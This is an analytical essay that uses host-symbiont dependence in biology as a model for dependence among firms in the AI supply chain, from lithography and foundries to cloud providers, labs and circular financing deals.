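Dependence can vary even within a single partnership. Green *Chlorella* algae live inside *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled freshwater organism, and supply it with sugar and oxygen in exchange for nitrogen compounds. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (2018), Minter, Lowe and colleagues tested how much each partner depended on the other in five host strains, each with its own algae. They cleared the algae from some hosts with chemicals and bright light, and broke other hosts open with ultrasound to release the algae alive.

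| Strain | Host alone | Alga alone | Which partner is dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186b | Grows slowly | Grows | Neither |
| HA1 | Grows slowly | Grows | Neither |
| CT39 | Declines | Grows | Host |
| HK1 | Dies | Grows | Host |
| Dd1 | Declines | Does not grow | Both |

No strain had a dependent alga and an independent host. A likely reason is that the alga fares worse in the partnership than the host does. *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (Lowe, Minter and colleagues, 2016) found that the alga always did worse inside the host than living free, while the host gained more from the algae as the light got brighter. The paper concludes that exploitation by the host, rather than mutual benefit, keeps this partnership stable. Natural selection should then favour algae that can still live outside the host.

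More dependent partnerships weren't more successful either. When the partners lived together, the two strains in which both could live alone had the highest growth rates, and HK1, whose host died without its algae, had the lowest.

Five strains are too few to establish a rule, and their history may have affected the result. Collectors took HK1 and Dd1 from the wild in 1990 and 1995, and 186b and HA1 in 2006 and 2010. Minter and colleagues suggest that dependence may have evolved during the older strains' longer time in the laboratory, and that in nature both partners may usually be able to live alone.

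### When giving up independence pays

A symbiont that can live either way seems to have the best of both worlds, so it's unclear why natural selection would ever favour giving that up. Nguyen and van Baalen built a mathematical model to find out. In it, a free-living symbiont reproduces at rate ρ, dies at rate μ and meets hosts at rate βH, where H is the number of hosts without a symbiont. Once in a host, it produces free-living offspring at rate τ and dies at rate ν. It may also be copied along with the host at rate σ. The number of offspring that a free-living symbiont leaves over its lifetime is

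R = [ρ + βH × τ / (ν − σ)] / (βH + μ)

The first term in the numerator represents offspring from free life, and the second, offspring produced through a host. Without a trade-off between the two, symbionts that reproduced both ways would always win. Nguyen and van Baalen therefore assume that effort spent on finding hosts leaves less for reproduction.

Suppose one type of symbiont reproduces at a rate of 0.5 a day when free and meets hosts at 0.5 a day. Another type doesn't reproduce when free but meets hosts at 1.5 a day. Both types die at a rate of 1 a day, whether free or in a host, and σ is zero. In a host, each type reproduces at its free-living rate plus a bonus. With a bonus of 1.5 a day, the independent type leaves 1.0 offspring and the dependent type 0.9. With a bonus of 3, they leave 1.5 and 1.8, so the dependent type now reproduces more.

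In the full model, natural selection favours complete dependence only under two conditions:

- A symbiont in a host must produce enough offspring to more than replace itself, so τ must be greater than ν − σ.
- Giving up some reproduction must increase the rate of meeting hosts by enough to make up for the loss. The increase it needs is smaller when hosts without symbionts are plentiful and when life in a host is more rewarding.

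These conditions are hard to meet, and Nguyen and van Baalen conclude that facultative symbiosis should be common. The model fits some natural cases. Certain fungi that live in plant roots reach new plants through spores that take a lot of resources to make, and these fungi can't reproduce without a plant even in a laboratory. Rhizobia make no spores and live freely in the soil. Other cases don't fit the model, such as the gut bacterium *Campylobacter jejuni*, which also makes no spores but seems unable to reproduce outside a host.

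The model holds the total number of hosts constant and does not let the host evolve. In *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025) let both partners evolve and limited how many joined pairs the environment could support. They found further reasons why complete dependence might never evolve.

### Ways back

In Nguyen and van Baalen's model, symbionts can return to living entirely on their own if living in a host yields too little or if hosts become extremely scarce. Real symbionts may not have this option. Reproduction in the model can rise and fall in small steps, whereas a bacterium that has lost hundreds of genes cannot recover them gradually.

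Some hosts have stopped depending on their mitochondria or plastids, but no mitochondrion or plastid is known to have returned to living on its own. Some parasites have lost the use of their mitochondria, though many of these keep shrunken remnants, and some single-celled parasites have lost the plastids their ancestors had. These hosts no longer needed the symbiont's function or could get it in another way, while the symbiont had no comparable alternative.

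### Stability before dependence

A species can safely lose a function only if something else already supplies it reliably. This suggests that steady association often comes before dependence. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) describe this order in symbionts of insects and their relatives in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*. New symbionts tend to be parasites, vertical transmission then favours a more mutual relationship, and hosts sometimes come to depend on them. The leprosy bacterium, which lives inside its host's immune cells, still carries more than 1,000 broken genes, many for functions it no longer needs there.

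Dependence can come before partners physically join or reproduce together. In Athreya and colleagues' model, mutual dependence evolves faster than joint reproduction. Figs and the wasps that pollinate them depend heavily on each other but have never reproduced as a unit. *Genesis of ectosymbiotic features based on commensalistic syntrophy* (Krishnan, Csiszár and colleagues, 2024) models the first step towards mitochondria. It starts with a microbe that lives entirely on another's waste and only later attaches itself to its supplier. The two species coexist stably before they join.

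Time together isn't enough by itself to make a host dependent on its partner. Fisher and colleagues had age estimates for 54 of the symbioses they studied, and hosts in the older ones were not significantly more dependent.

The surviving pairs are also a biased sample. Species that came to depend on an unreliable partner have mostly died out, so the dependent pairs biologists can study tend to be stable whether or not dependence made them so. The argument about AI firms is that dependence makes a relationship stable, but in much of biology the causation may run the other way. A chip designer that closes its own factory after years of reliable deliveries from a foundry becomes dependent because the relationship has been stable. Its dependence doesn't guarantee that the foundry will remain reliable.

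## Which AI firms depend on which, and how hard each is to replace

Premise 2 is that the firms cannot do without one another. The removal test that biologists use on symbioses also works for companies, with sales in place of fitness. If a bakery would sell 1,000 loaves a day with its usual mill and 400 without it, its dependence on the mill (D) is 60 per cent. Nobody can remove TSMC to see what happens to Nvidia, so the evidence has to come from market shares, company filings and the few cases in which trade has stopped.

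### The loss today and the loss later

The 60 per cent is the bakery's loss in the first week. A month later it may have found another mill, and D may have fallen to 2 per cent because the flour now costs slightly more to transport. In the 1970s, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called these two kinds of loss sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and expensively a change in one place affects another, and vulnerability is the cost of adjusting when no alternative is at hand. The bakery is sensitive to losing its mill but not very vulnerable.

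Eurasia Review's *No Chip Is An Island* applies the distinction to Nvidia. When the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, its shares fell by as much as 14.3 per cent in early trading and closed 4.3 per cent lower. The fall reflected sensitivity, since every supplier could still deliver, and the board reinstated Huang ten days later. If factories in Taiwan or South Korea stopped working, Nvidia would have no quick substitute for them.

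American export controls on China have come close to a real test of what happens when a supplier is removed. In 2025, Huang said the controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips from 95 to 50 per cent, and Nvidia now assumes in its forecasts that it will sell no data-centre processors there. Its total revenue still doubled in the year to October 2026. Losing access to the best chips slowed Chinese companies down, but they also began building their own chips faster. The test is imperfect because the controls came in stages and a boom elsewhere gave Nvidia other buyers, but it suggests that Nvidia lost less than its Chinese customers did, and that their loss should shrink with time.

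A firm can also depend completely on a layer without depending much on any one firm in it. The single-celled *Euplotes*, for example, needs *Polynucleobacter* bacteria inside it but can replace the ones it has. Similarly, an AI lab that rents equal amounts of computing power from three cloud providers would lose all of it if all three stopped supplying it, but only a third if one did, and it could reduce that loss by renting more elsewhere.

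Renting more elsewhere requires someone to have capacity to spare. If a supplier with market share s disappears and its rivals are already working flat out, they have to increase their output by

s / (1 − s)

to fill the gap. For a supplier with a fifth of the market, that is 25 per cent, which the rivals might manage in a year or two. For a supplier with nine tenths of the market, it is 900 per cent.

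### Where suppliers are few

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score makes it easier to picture, because the result is the number of equal firms that would produce that score.

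| Market | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Concentration rises steeply towards the start of the supply chain. Beyond the firms in the table, countries dominate. China, for example, produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

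The row for frontier models is the least reliable. Its data come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, and OpenRouter's users may not be typical.

Akimitsu also reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, has about 86 per cent of the AI accelerator market. This figure needs some caution, because the study credits it to a 2021 report in one place and to analysts' estimates for 2025 in another. More recently, on an earnings call in August, NVIDIA (2026) put capital spending by the five largest cloud and internet companies, the hyperscalers, at nearly $800 billion for 2026. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were about $152 billion in the nine months to October, or roughly a quarter of nine months' spending at that rate. The rest has to cover land, buildings, power equipment and other data-centre costs, as well as other companies' chips. Nvidia's share of the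 spending is therefore consistent with it dominating the accelerator market, but isn't enough to confirm the 86 per cent figure.

A high index doesn't prove that a firm has power over its customers. As Akimitsu notes, a firm may hold a large share because it is more efficient, and buyers might go elsewhere if it raised its prices. The index is more informative here than in most markets because each row is a single step that is hard to work around. But it measures only concentration among sellers, so a monopolist scores 10,000 whether it has one customer or a thousand, even though with only one it would lose all its sales if that customer left.

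### A map of the links

Cen and colleagues studied the connections between firms rather than their market shares. They started with 36 large model providers. For each provider and each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for news of partnerships, investments, mergers and similar events. A language model processed every page twice and recorded which firms supplied which. The researchers merged different names for the same company and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times.

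The researchers checked 50 of the extracted links by hand. Forty-five matched their source on all five points examined, four had sources the researchers could no longer check, and one wrongly described an established relationship as a proposal. That is a good result for an automated method, though about 80 per cent of the links in the network have only one supporting document each.

The hardware part of the network is the most concentrated. It contains 740 companies, but its links are as concentrated as they would be if just 18 companies shared them equally. The AI model part contains 1,204 companies, and the equivalent number is about 28. The study's index counts recorded links, so a small contract counts as much as a huge one. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

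TSMC came first in a ranking of organisations by how far upstream they are, meaning how much they supply others rather than receive. Groq, a much smaller chip company, came second, and ASML wasn't in the top six, probably because the network is sparsest far from the model providers.

The most connected organisations were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, in that order. The number of connections a firm has is a poor guide to how hard it is to replace, and better-connected firms may even be easier to replace. ASML has few customers because only a few companies can use its machines. Google does many things that other firms also do, which gives it many connections.

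### From lithography to the labs

**ASML and the foundries.** No other company makes extreme ultraviolet machines, so a foundry that lost ASML couldn't switch to another supplier. The machines it already owns would keep running until they needed parts or servicing that only ASML provides. Its sensitivity to losing ASML is therefore fairly low, but its vulnerability is extreme. ASML depends on ZEISS for optics, on TRUMPF for lasers, and on the handful of chipmakers able to use machines that can cost around $400 million each. It couldn't easily replace TSMC as a customer, because a new buyer would first have to become a leading chipmaker.

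**TSMC and the chip designers.** TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced processors and does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Its packaging rivals would have to grow tenfold to replace it. Akimitsu also reports that 92 per cent of leading-edge chip manufacturing takes place in Taiwan, but this figure dates from 2021 and is not specific to TSMC. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, but adapting a design to another foundry's process is likely to take a year or more. Losing a designer would hurt TSMC less, because others are waiting for the same production lines, at least while demand is this strong.

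**Memory makers and Nvidia.** SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. The largest supplier has a share of about 57 per cent. Given that share and the index, the other two have about 22 and 21 per cent. To replace the largest supplier's output, the other two would have to increase theirs by 133 per cent, compared with 27 per cent to replace the smallest's. According to Eurasia Review, SK hynix was expected to supply more than half of the memory Nvidia needed in 2026.

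During a shortage, none of the three memory suppliers can replace another, although having three would normally make a buyer fairly safe. CIO Dive reports that Nvidia expects the memory bottleneck to last until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. Nvidia has responded by committing to buy years ahead. Its commitments for supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it attributed the latest rise mainly to memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

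Memory also shows that a supplier can hurt a buyer without leaving. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics here:

∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

The effect of a rise in an input's price depends on that input's share of the product's cost. If an input makes up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds only 0.1 per cent to the total, so the only real danger with such inputs, which include gallium, is that supplies stop. Memory is a much larger part of the cost of an accelerator, so a price rise matters even if every delivery arrives. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions" in August, CFO Dive reports, and she expected prices to rise further in 2027, according to Manufacturing Dive.

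The largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers, accounted for 52 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia's figures show that their share rose from 42 per cent in early 2024 to 62 per cent in the quarter to January 2026, then fell as sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses grew faster. Nvidia has therefore become less dependent on the hyperscalers, but by less than the fall in their share implies, because it helps some of those smaller clouds to expand.

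Nvidia's dependence on any one cloud provider is harder to measure. In the same quarter, three direct customers provided 14, 11 and 11 per cent of revenue, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). A direct customer is whoever pays Nvidia, often a server manufacturer that builds machines for several cloud providers. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* estimates that 76 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe. A cloud provider that buys through several manufacturers could be more important to Nvidia than any direct customer.

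**Cloud providers and the labs.** A lab can choose among three large cloud providers and many smaller ones. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that a customer who has adapted data, security procedures and staff skills to one provider can face substantial costs in switching to another. The labs are also big customers. Cen and colleagues recorded a commitment by OpenAI in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. In August 2026, Nvidia put the whole cloud industry's order backlog at more than $2 trillion, so OpenAI's commitment equals up to an eighth of that amount.

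The table puts the five links side by side. Except for memory, the switching times are rough estimates.

| Supplier and buyer | Supplier's market share | Alternatives | Time to switch | Buyer's importance to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC | 100% of extreme ultraviolet machines | None | No date in sight | Very high, as few firms can use the machines |
| TSMC and Nvidia | About 90% of advanced packaging | Samsung and Intel, in part | Years | High, but other designers want the capacity |
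| SK hynix and Nvidia | About 57% of high-bandwidth memory | Samsung and Micron, both short of capacity | At least until January 2028 | High, but rival chip designers need memory too |
| Nvidia and a cloud provider | About 86% of accelerators (uncertain) | AMD, in-house chips | One to several years | 52% of sales for all hyperscalers, far less for each |
| Cloud provider and AI lab | 63% for the top three together | Other clouds, own data centres | Months to years | High where a lab has promised large purchases |

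### A break between Nvidia and one customer

The link between Nvidia and a cloud provider that accounts for 14 per cent of its sales would be lopsided. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, or about $463 billion a year at that rate, so if the two stopped trading for a year, the lost trade would be worth about $65 billion.

Nvidia can offer those chips to its other customers, who would have to buy about 16 per cent more than they do now to take them all. NVIDIA (2026) mentions supply constraints in its report for the quarter to July, so many customers would probably be glad to buy more. If they take three quarters of the chips, Nvidia loses about $16 billion, or 3.5 per cent of its revenue.

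The cloud provider has a much harder task. If Nvidia makes 86 per cent of all accelerators, the provider was buying about 12 per cent of the world's supply from it. Nvidia's rivals together make only 14 per cent, so the provider would need about 86 per cent of their output to replace everything, and other buyers have presumably reserved most of that output. If the provider got a third of their output, it would replace about 39 per cent of its Nvidia purchases.

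| | Nvidia | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Trade that stops | $65 billion of sales | $65 billion of equipment |
| Replaced within the year | $49 billion | $25 billion |
| Lost | $16 billion | $40 billion |
| Loss in proportion | 3.5% of all sales | 61% of purchases from Nvidia |

The two percentages in the last row measure different things. A cloud provider's existing chips would keep running, so losing 61 per cent of its new ones would mostly stop its growth. It could also rent Nvidia chips from a smaller cloud company that still had them. Even so, the provider would lose more than twice as much as Nvidia in dollars, and it would have to compete for scarce chips, while Nvidia would only have to contact other buyers.

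The result depends heavily on the shortage. If demand fell and every chipmaker had idle capacity, the provider could replace Nvidia's chips more easily, and Nvidia might find no other buyers. It would then lose the full $65 billion while still owing its own suppliers for what it had ordered. Of its $390 billion in commitments, $203 billion falls due in fiscal 2028. Which of the two firms depends more on the other can therefore change within a couple of years, even if neither gets better or worse at its job.

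The asymmetry between Nvidia and any single hyperscaler also nearly disappears when one looks at whole layers of the supply chain. If every hyperscaler stopped buying from Nvidia, it would lose about $240 billion a year, and no other group of customers could absorb that many chips. If Nvidia stopped supplying all of them, its rivals would have to make about four times as much as they do now to fill the gap.

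### Chips of their own and second suppliers

The largest customers in the AI supply chain are looking for alternatives to the single chip supplier they depend on. Google designs accelerators called TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, and Microsoft has Maia. OpenAI has worked on a chip with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into finished processors. Broadcom is among the six organisations furthest upstream in the network that Cen and colleagues mapped.

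This is part of a longer trend. Frost and colleagues divide the supply chain into five layers and find that the largest publicly listed American AI firms worked in an average of two layers each in the early 2000s and now work in three to four. ASML, TSMC and SK hynix have remained specialists. So the firms that are integrating are mainly customers of the suppliers that are hardest to replace, and they are moving into chip design rather than chip manufacturing or lithography.

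Hyperscalers that make their own chips still buy from Nvidia. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would add two million of its processors over two years, even though Amazon makes its own. Nvidia's sales to all hyperscalers rose by 71 per cent in the year to October. Use of in-house chips may be growing even faster, in which case Nvidia's share of the market could be falling while its sales rise. Its sales to other data-centre customers, few of whom design chips, rose by 195 per cent. Sales to this group could have grown faster because hyperscalers are meeting more of their demand with their own chips, or simply because smaller clouds grew quickly from a low base.

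An in-house chip can reduce a provider's dependence on a supplier without fully replacing the supplier's product. In the worked example, the provider could replace 39 per cent of its purchases from Nvidia in the first year. If it also had a tested chip of its own, already running its software, and enough reserved manufacturing capacity to replace another 30 per cent, its loss would fall from 61 to 31 per cent. Both sides know this before any break, so the in-house chip changes the relationship even if the provider never expands its use.

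The labs are also spreading their purchases. Anthropic, which has close ties to Google and Amazon, agreed in November 2025 to use Nvidia's systems directly for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of capacity (NVIDIA, 2025). Microsoft is OpenAI's oldest large supplier, and the two appear together in all 48 months that Cen and colleagues covered. But by April 2026, one document in their collection described the partnership as no longer exclusive. Others show OpenAI offering its models through Google's cloud and developing a data-centre cluster in the United Arab Emirates with the technology company G42.

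Some new contracts, however, make suppliers harder to replace. Nvidia's quarterly report describes a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. With limited exceptions, the campus will host only Nvidia's computing equipment. Even a lab with many suppliers can therefore be unable to replace the one at a particular site for two decades.

The main objection to the move toward in-house chips is that a new chip design still needs a factory. TSMC makes most in-house chips as well as Nvidia's, both need the same high-bandwidth memory, and the factories need ASML's machines. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* makes a related point about models, that several apparently competing products may rely on the same cloud or chip supplier.

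The objection is right about the earliest layers of the chain, and in-house chips may even strengthen TSMC's position. Suppose TSMC has 100 units of advanced capacity and sells 60 to Nvidia and 10 each to four other designers. Three cloud providers then replace half of Nvidia's chips with their own designs and order 10 units each from TSMC, so Nvidia's orders fall to 30. TSMC still sells everything it makes, but its largest customer now takes 30 per cent of its capacity instead of 60, so losing that customer would do less damage. All eight designers depend on TSMC as much as the original five did.

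Despite this objection, the customers still gain something. A cloud provider with its own design no longer needs both Nvidia and TSMC for every chip, so one fewer company could stop it growing. It can also keep working if Nvidia's designs fall behind or Nvidia gives priority to someone else. However, a halt at TSMC would do it just as much damage as before.

### Which dependence is mutual

ASML and TSMC come closest to the mutual dependence that premise 2 describes. Neither could replace the other within a few years at any price. SK hynix and Nvidia also need each other. The memory shortage currently gives SK hynix the stronger position, but new capacity at its two rivals should weaken that position again.

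Smaller chip designers need TSMC far more than it needs any of them. As long as chips are scarce, a typical cloud provider also depends on Nvidia far more than Nvidia depends on it. The imbalance is even greater between a small lab and a large cloud provider, which has thousands of other customers.

Dependence on particular firms is falling fastest in the middle and at the end of the supply chain, where cloud providers are developing alternatives to Nvidia and large labs are renting from more than one cloud provider. There is no comparable move away from ASML, and little away from TSMC. Any serious alternative would need years of investment. The cloud providers and labs that are becoming less dependent are also the firms that decide how to train and release AI models.

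Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for layers of the supply chain than for individual firms. No lab can work without chips, and chipmakers would lose much of their business without labs. But only firms can make agreements and bear the burden of keeping them. Most pairs of firms in the chain could survive without each other, though one would usually lose far more.

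## How far the partners' fortunes are tied together

Premise 3 is that because the firms depend on one another, each gains or loses when the others do. This doesn't always follow, as parasites show. A flu virus can't reproduce outside a host's cells, so its dependence is complete by the removal test, yet it makes its host ill and sometimes kills it. The virus always needs some host, but by then it has usually spread to someone else, so it doesn't need any one host for long.

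### Symbionts that stay and symbionts that leave

A vertically transmitted symbiont suffers from the harm it does to its host. If *Buchnera* bacteria weaken an aphid so that she has half as many offspring, the bacteria have half as many young aphids to live in. A horizontally transmitted symbiont can weaken one host and then infect an unrelated one.

A simplified rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that helping its host costs a symbiont c offspring, and that the healthier host would return b offspring to a symbiont whose descendants all stayed with it. If only a share v of the symbiont's future runs through this host, helping pays when

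v × b > c

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1. A symbiont with v = 0.9 gets back 2.7 for the one unit of effort it spends on helping, so natural selection favours helping. With v = 0.2 it gets back only 0.6 and does better by keeping its effort for itself. The break-even point is v = 1/3.

The rule also covers harm. Suppose draining the host brings 1 extra offspring now, but does damage that would leave a permanent resident with 3 fewer later. The symbiont with v = 0.9 loses overall by draining the host, while the one with v = 0.2 gains.

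Biologists call this incentive partner-fidelity feedback. A symbiont that will stay in its host harms itself by harming the host, so the host doesn't have to detect and punish cheats, as legumes and squid do through sanctions.

The rule doesn't include dependence. The fitness losses that Fisher and colleagues compared show how much a host needs its symbiont, whereas v concerns the symbiont's future. These don't always go together. The giant tubeworm, for example, can't live without its bacteria, but they reach it from the sea.

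The rule assumes that the host carries only one strain of symbiont. If three unrelated strains share the host equally, a strain that helps gets only a third of the benefit. At v = 0.9 its return falls from 2.7 to 0.9, which is less than it gives up by helping, so even a symbiont that is almost certain to stay does better by leaving the work to the others. Suppliers that share a customer have the same problem. If one of them gives a struggling customer easier terms, the others benefit without easing their own.

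### What a company has in place of offspring

Applying the rule to companies requires a substitute for reproduction. Survival is the nearest equivalent, but it is too coarse. Nvidia would survive the failure of any single customer, so its v would be zero for almost every customer, even those whose failure would cost it billions. Access to capital is another candidate, since a company that investors value highly can raise money cheaply and grow, but share prices also move for reasons unrelated to a partner.

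Future orders work best for a supplier. Its v is then the share of its expected profit that it would lose for good if this customer failed:

v = s × (1 − q)

Here s is the customer's share of the supplier's profit, and q is the fraction of that business the supplier would win back from other customers if this one failed. Take a chip supplier that sells equally to four labs, so s is 0.25. If one lab fails and its users move to the other three, which then order more chips, q might be 0.6 and v only 0.1. If b is 3, help that costs the supplier 1 returns 0.3 to it.

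A supplier that sells to every lab therefore resembles a horizontally transmitted symbiont. It needs labs but has little reason to make sacrifices for any particular one.

This changes if one lab's failure hurts the others. Suppose a lab's collapse frightens lenders so badly that the other labs together cut their orders by the same amount the supplier has already lost. Then q is −1 and v is 0.5, twice the lab's share of the supplier's business. So how much a supplier should care about one customer depends on how that customer's failure would affect the others.

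The comparison with reproduction is imperfect in several ways. A mitochondrion does not outlive its cell, but when a cloud company goes bankrupt, its data centres can pass to a new owner who still needs chips. Shareholders can sell before the trouble arrives. A company, unlike a symbiont, can also change its own v by signing a contract or buying shares.

### Stakes, guarantees and promised purchases

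AI companies have tied their fortunes together on a large scale through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts, and the customer commits to buy from the supplier. In February 2026, for example, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások*.

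Shares in a customer give the supplier part of the customer's gains and losses. Suppose help that costs the supplier 1 raises the customer's value by 10. A 5 per cent stake returns 0.5. Adding the 0.3 from future orders in the example above brings the total to 0.8, which is less than the cost. With a 10 per cent stake, the total rises to 1.3, and helping becomes worthwhile.

A lender or guarantor loses if the customer fails but gains nothing extra if the customer does very well, so it has a stronger interest in the customer's survival than in its success. A purchase commitment gives the supplier a similar interest, because it receives the agreed payments whether the customer is thriving or merely solvent, and the commitment leaves the customer less free to leave the supplier.

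CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer and smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Nvidia's support for it has included share purchases, revenue guarantees and credit backing, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Turmoil* (2026). Under an agreement worth at least $6.3 billion that runs until April 2032, Nvidia will also buy any covered computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers.

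CoreWeave needs the support. Világgazdaság reports that its revenue more than doubled in a year, to about $2.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that it lost $626 million and had net interest costs of $640 million.

None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gives two possible reasons for such deals. A supplier may understand a customer's needs better than an outside investor does, and the customer secures scarce capacity.

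### How much of the industry is involved

The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. The deals provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments, according to Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. These totals can't be meaningfully added together, since they measure ownership, borrowing and promised business. The recipients promised about $4.70 of purchases for every dollar of equity.

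Hyperscalers led the equity investments, which went to financially weaker AI companies. Financial Express reports that these companies owe about $320 billion of the debt, including debt that the investors guarantee. A few of them account for most of the financing and most of the promised revenue.

The IMF describes the danger as "wrong-way risk". In finance, the term usually means that a firm's exposure to a partner grows just as the partner becomes more likely to fail. Here, if a lab runs into trouble, its supplier's shares in the lab and loans to it lose value while the lab's orders dry up. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, reports that Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called this a "triple whammy".

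Premise 3 depends on the same wrong-way risk that worries the IMF about financial stability, because a supplier with that risk can't easily walk away from its customer's problems. But the dependence is uneven. The IMF regards the investors as generally sound, so most could survive a recipient's failure, while a recipient might not survive losing its investor.

The ties are also recent. In October 2025, the IMF's then chief economist said that equity rather than debt was financing most of the boom, so a correction would not necessarily spread through the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*. In April 2026, the IMF still thought circular financing had a modest effect on financial stability.

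A BIS study published on 1 October 2026 covers many more firms. Világgazdaság reports that the researchers examined 1,246 AI companies and found 972 investment links among them between 2021 and 2025. Investments between companies that also did business with each other made up 46.4 per cent of the total value. *The geography of AI firms* (2026), an earlier BIS paper, sorts the same number of companies, in 32 economies, into five layers, so the new study probably builds on its data set.

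The 46.4 per cent figure is based on the full value of each funding round, so if a chip supplier puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion counts. The figure shows that investors and trading partners overlap a great deal, but not that nearly half the money came from suppliers, still less that it went back to them.

Outsiders also struggle to judge how closely any two firms are tied. The BIS said in its annual report in June that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and that a borrower might pledge the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026). If two lenders rely on the same chips as security, each is more exposed than it thinks.

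### Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic

In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal that shows how different the promises inside one arrangement can be.

| Part of the deal | Amount | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | An upper limit |
| Nvidia invests in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | An upper limit |
| Anthropic buys capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | $30 billion | A purchase commitment |
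| Anthropic uses Nvidia's systems | One gigawatt to begin with | A planned amount of capacity |

These figures are commitments rather than payments. The investors may put in less than the "up to" amounts, and Microsoft earns the $30 billion only as it provides the capacity and Anthropic pays for it. Amazon likewise committed $50 billion to OpenAI, with $15 billion in the first instalment and the rest subject to conditions.

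To see what the stake adds, suppose Microsoft has invested the full $5 billion and Anthropic has bought half of the promised capacity when Anthropic gets into serious trouble. The stake loses 80 per cent of its value, and the remaining $15 billion of orders disappear. If Microsoft makes a 30 per cent profit on such orders, its losses are as follows.

| | Nobody else rents the capacity | Others rent two thirds of it |
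|---|---|---|
| Loss on the stake | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Lost profit on orders | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $8.5 billion | $5.5 billion |

The stake almost doubles Microsoft's loss in the first case and more than triples it in the second. When computing power is scarce, a cloud provider can replace a customer fairly easily, but it still bears the loss on its shares in that customer. Equity therefore does the most to tie a supplier's fortunes to a customer's during a shortage, because the supplier then depends least on that customer's business.

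The amounts are small for Nvidia. Its maximum investment of $10 billion equals about eight days of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Losing all of it would barely affect Nvidia's ability to keep doing business with its other customers.

Microsoft also has a much larger stake in Anthropic's rival OpenAI. In October 2025 it held about 27 per cent of the company and valued that holding at roughly $135 billion. If Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI, Microsoft gains through Anthropic and loses through OpenAI. Its fortunes are tied to both labs, so it has little reason to want either to beat the other.

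### Suppliers to a race

A chip supplier can be closely tied to AI labs and still have its income depend on how much they spend rather than on how well they do.

A standard model of contests makes the difference clear. Suppose n labs compete for a prize worth P, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If each lab chooses its spending to maximise its own expected profit, each spends

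x = P × (n − 1) / n²

With four labs and a prize of 100, each spends 18.75 for a one-in-four chance of winning. If all four spent half as much, each would have the same chance and a larger profit. But if one lab cut its spending alone, the main effect would be to lower its own chance of winning and raise the others'.

Now suppose all the spending goes to one chip supplier, which keeps half of it as profit.

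| | Full race | Every lab spends half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' total spending | 75 | 37.5 |
| Labs' total profit | 25 | 62.5 |
| Supplier's profit | 37.5 | 18.75 |

The labs would gain 37.5 from restraint and the supplier would lose 18.75. The supplier would prefer restraint only if it owned more than half of the four labs combined. With smaller stakes, it would bear some of the labs' losses from the race but still want the race to continue. Restraint would make the five firms 18.75 better off in total, but the supplier would share in that gain only through a side payment or a merger.

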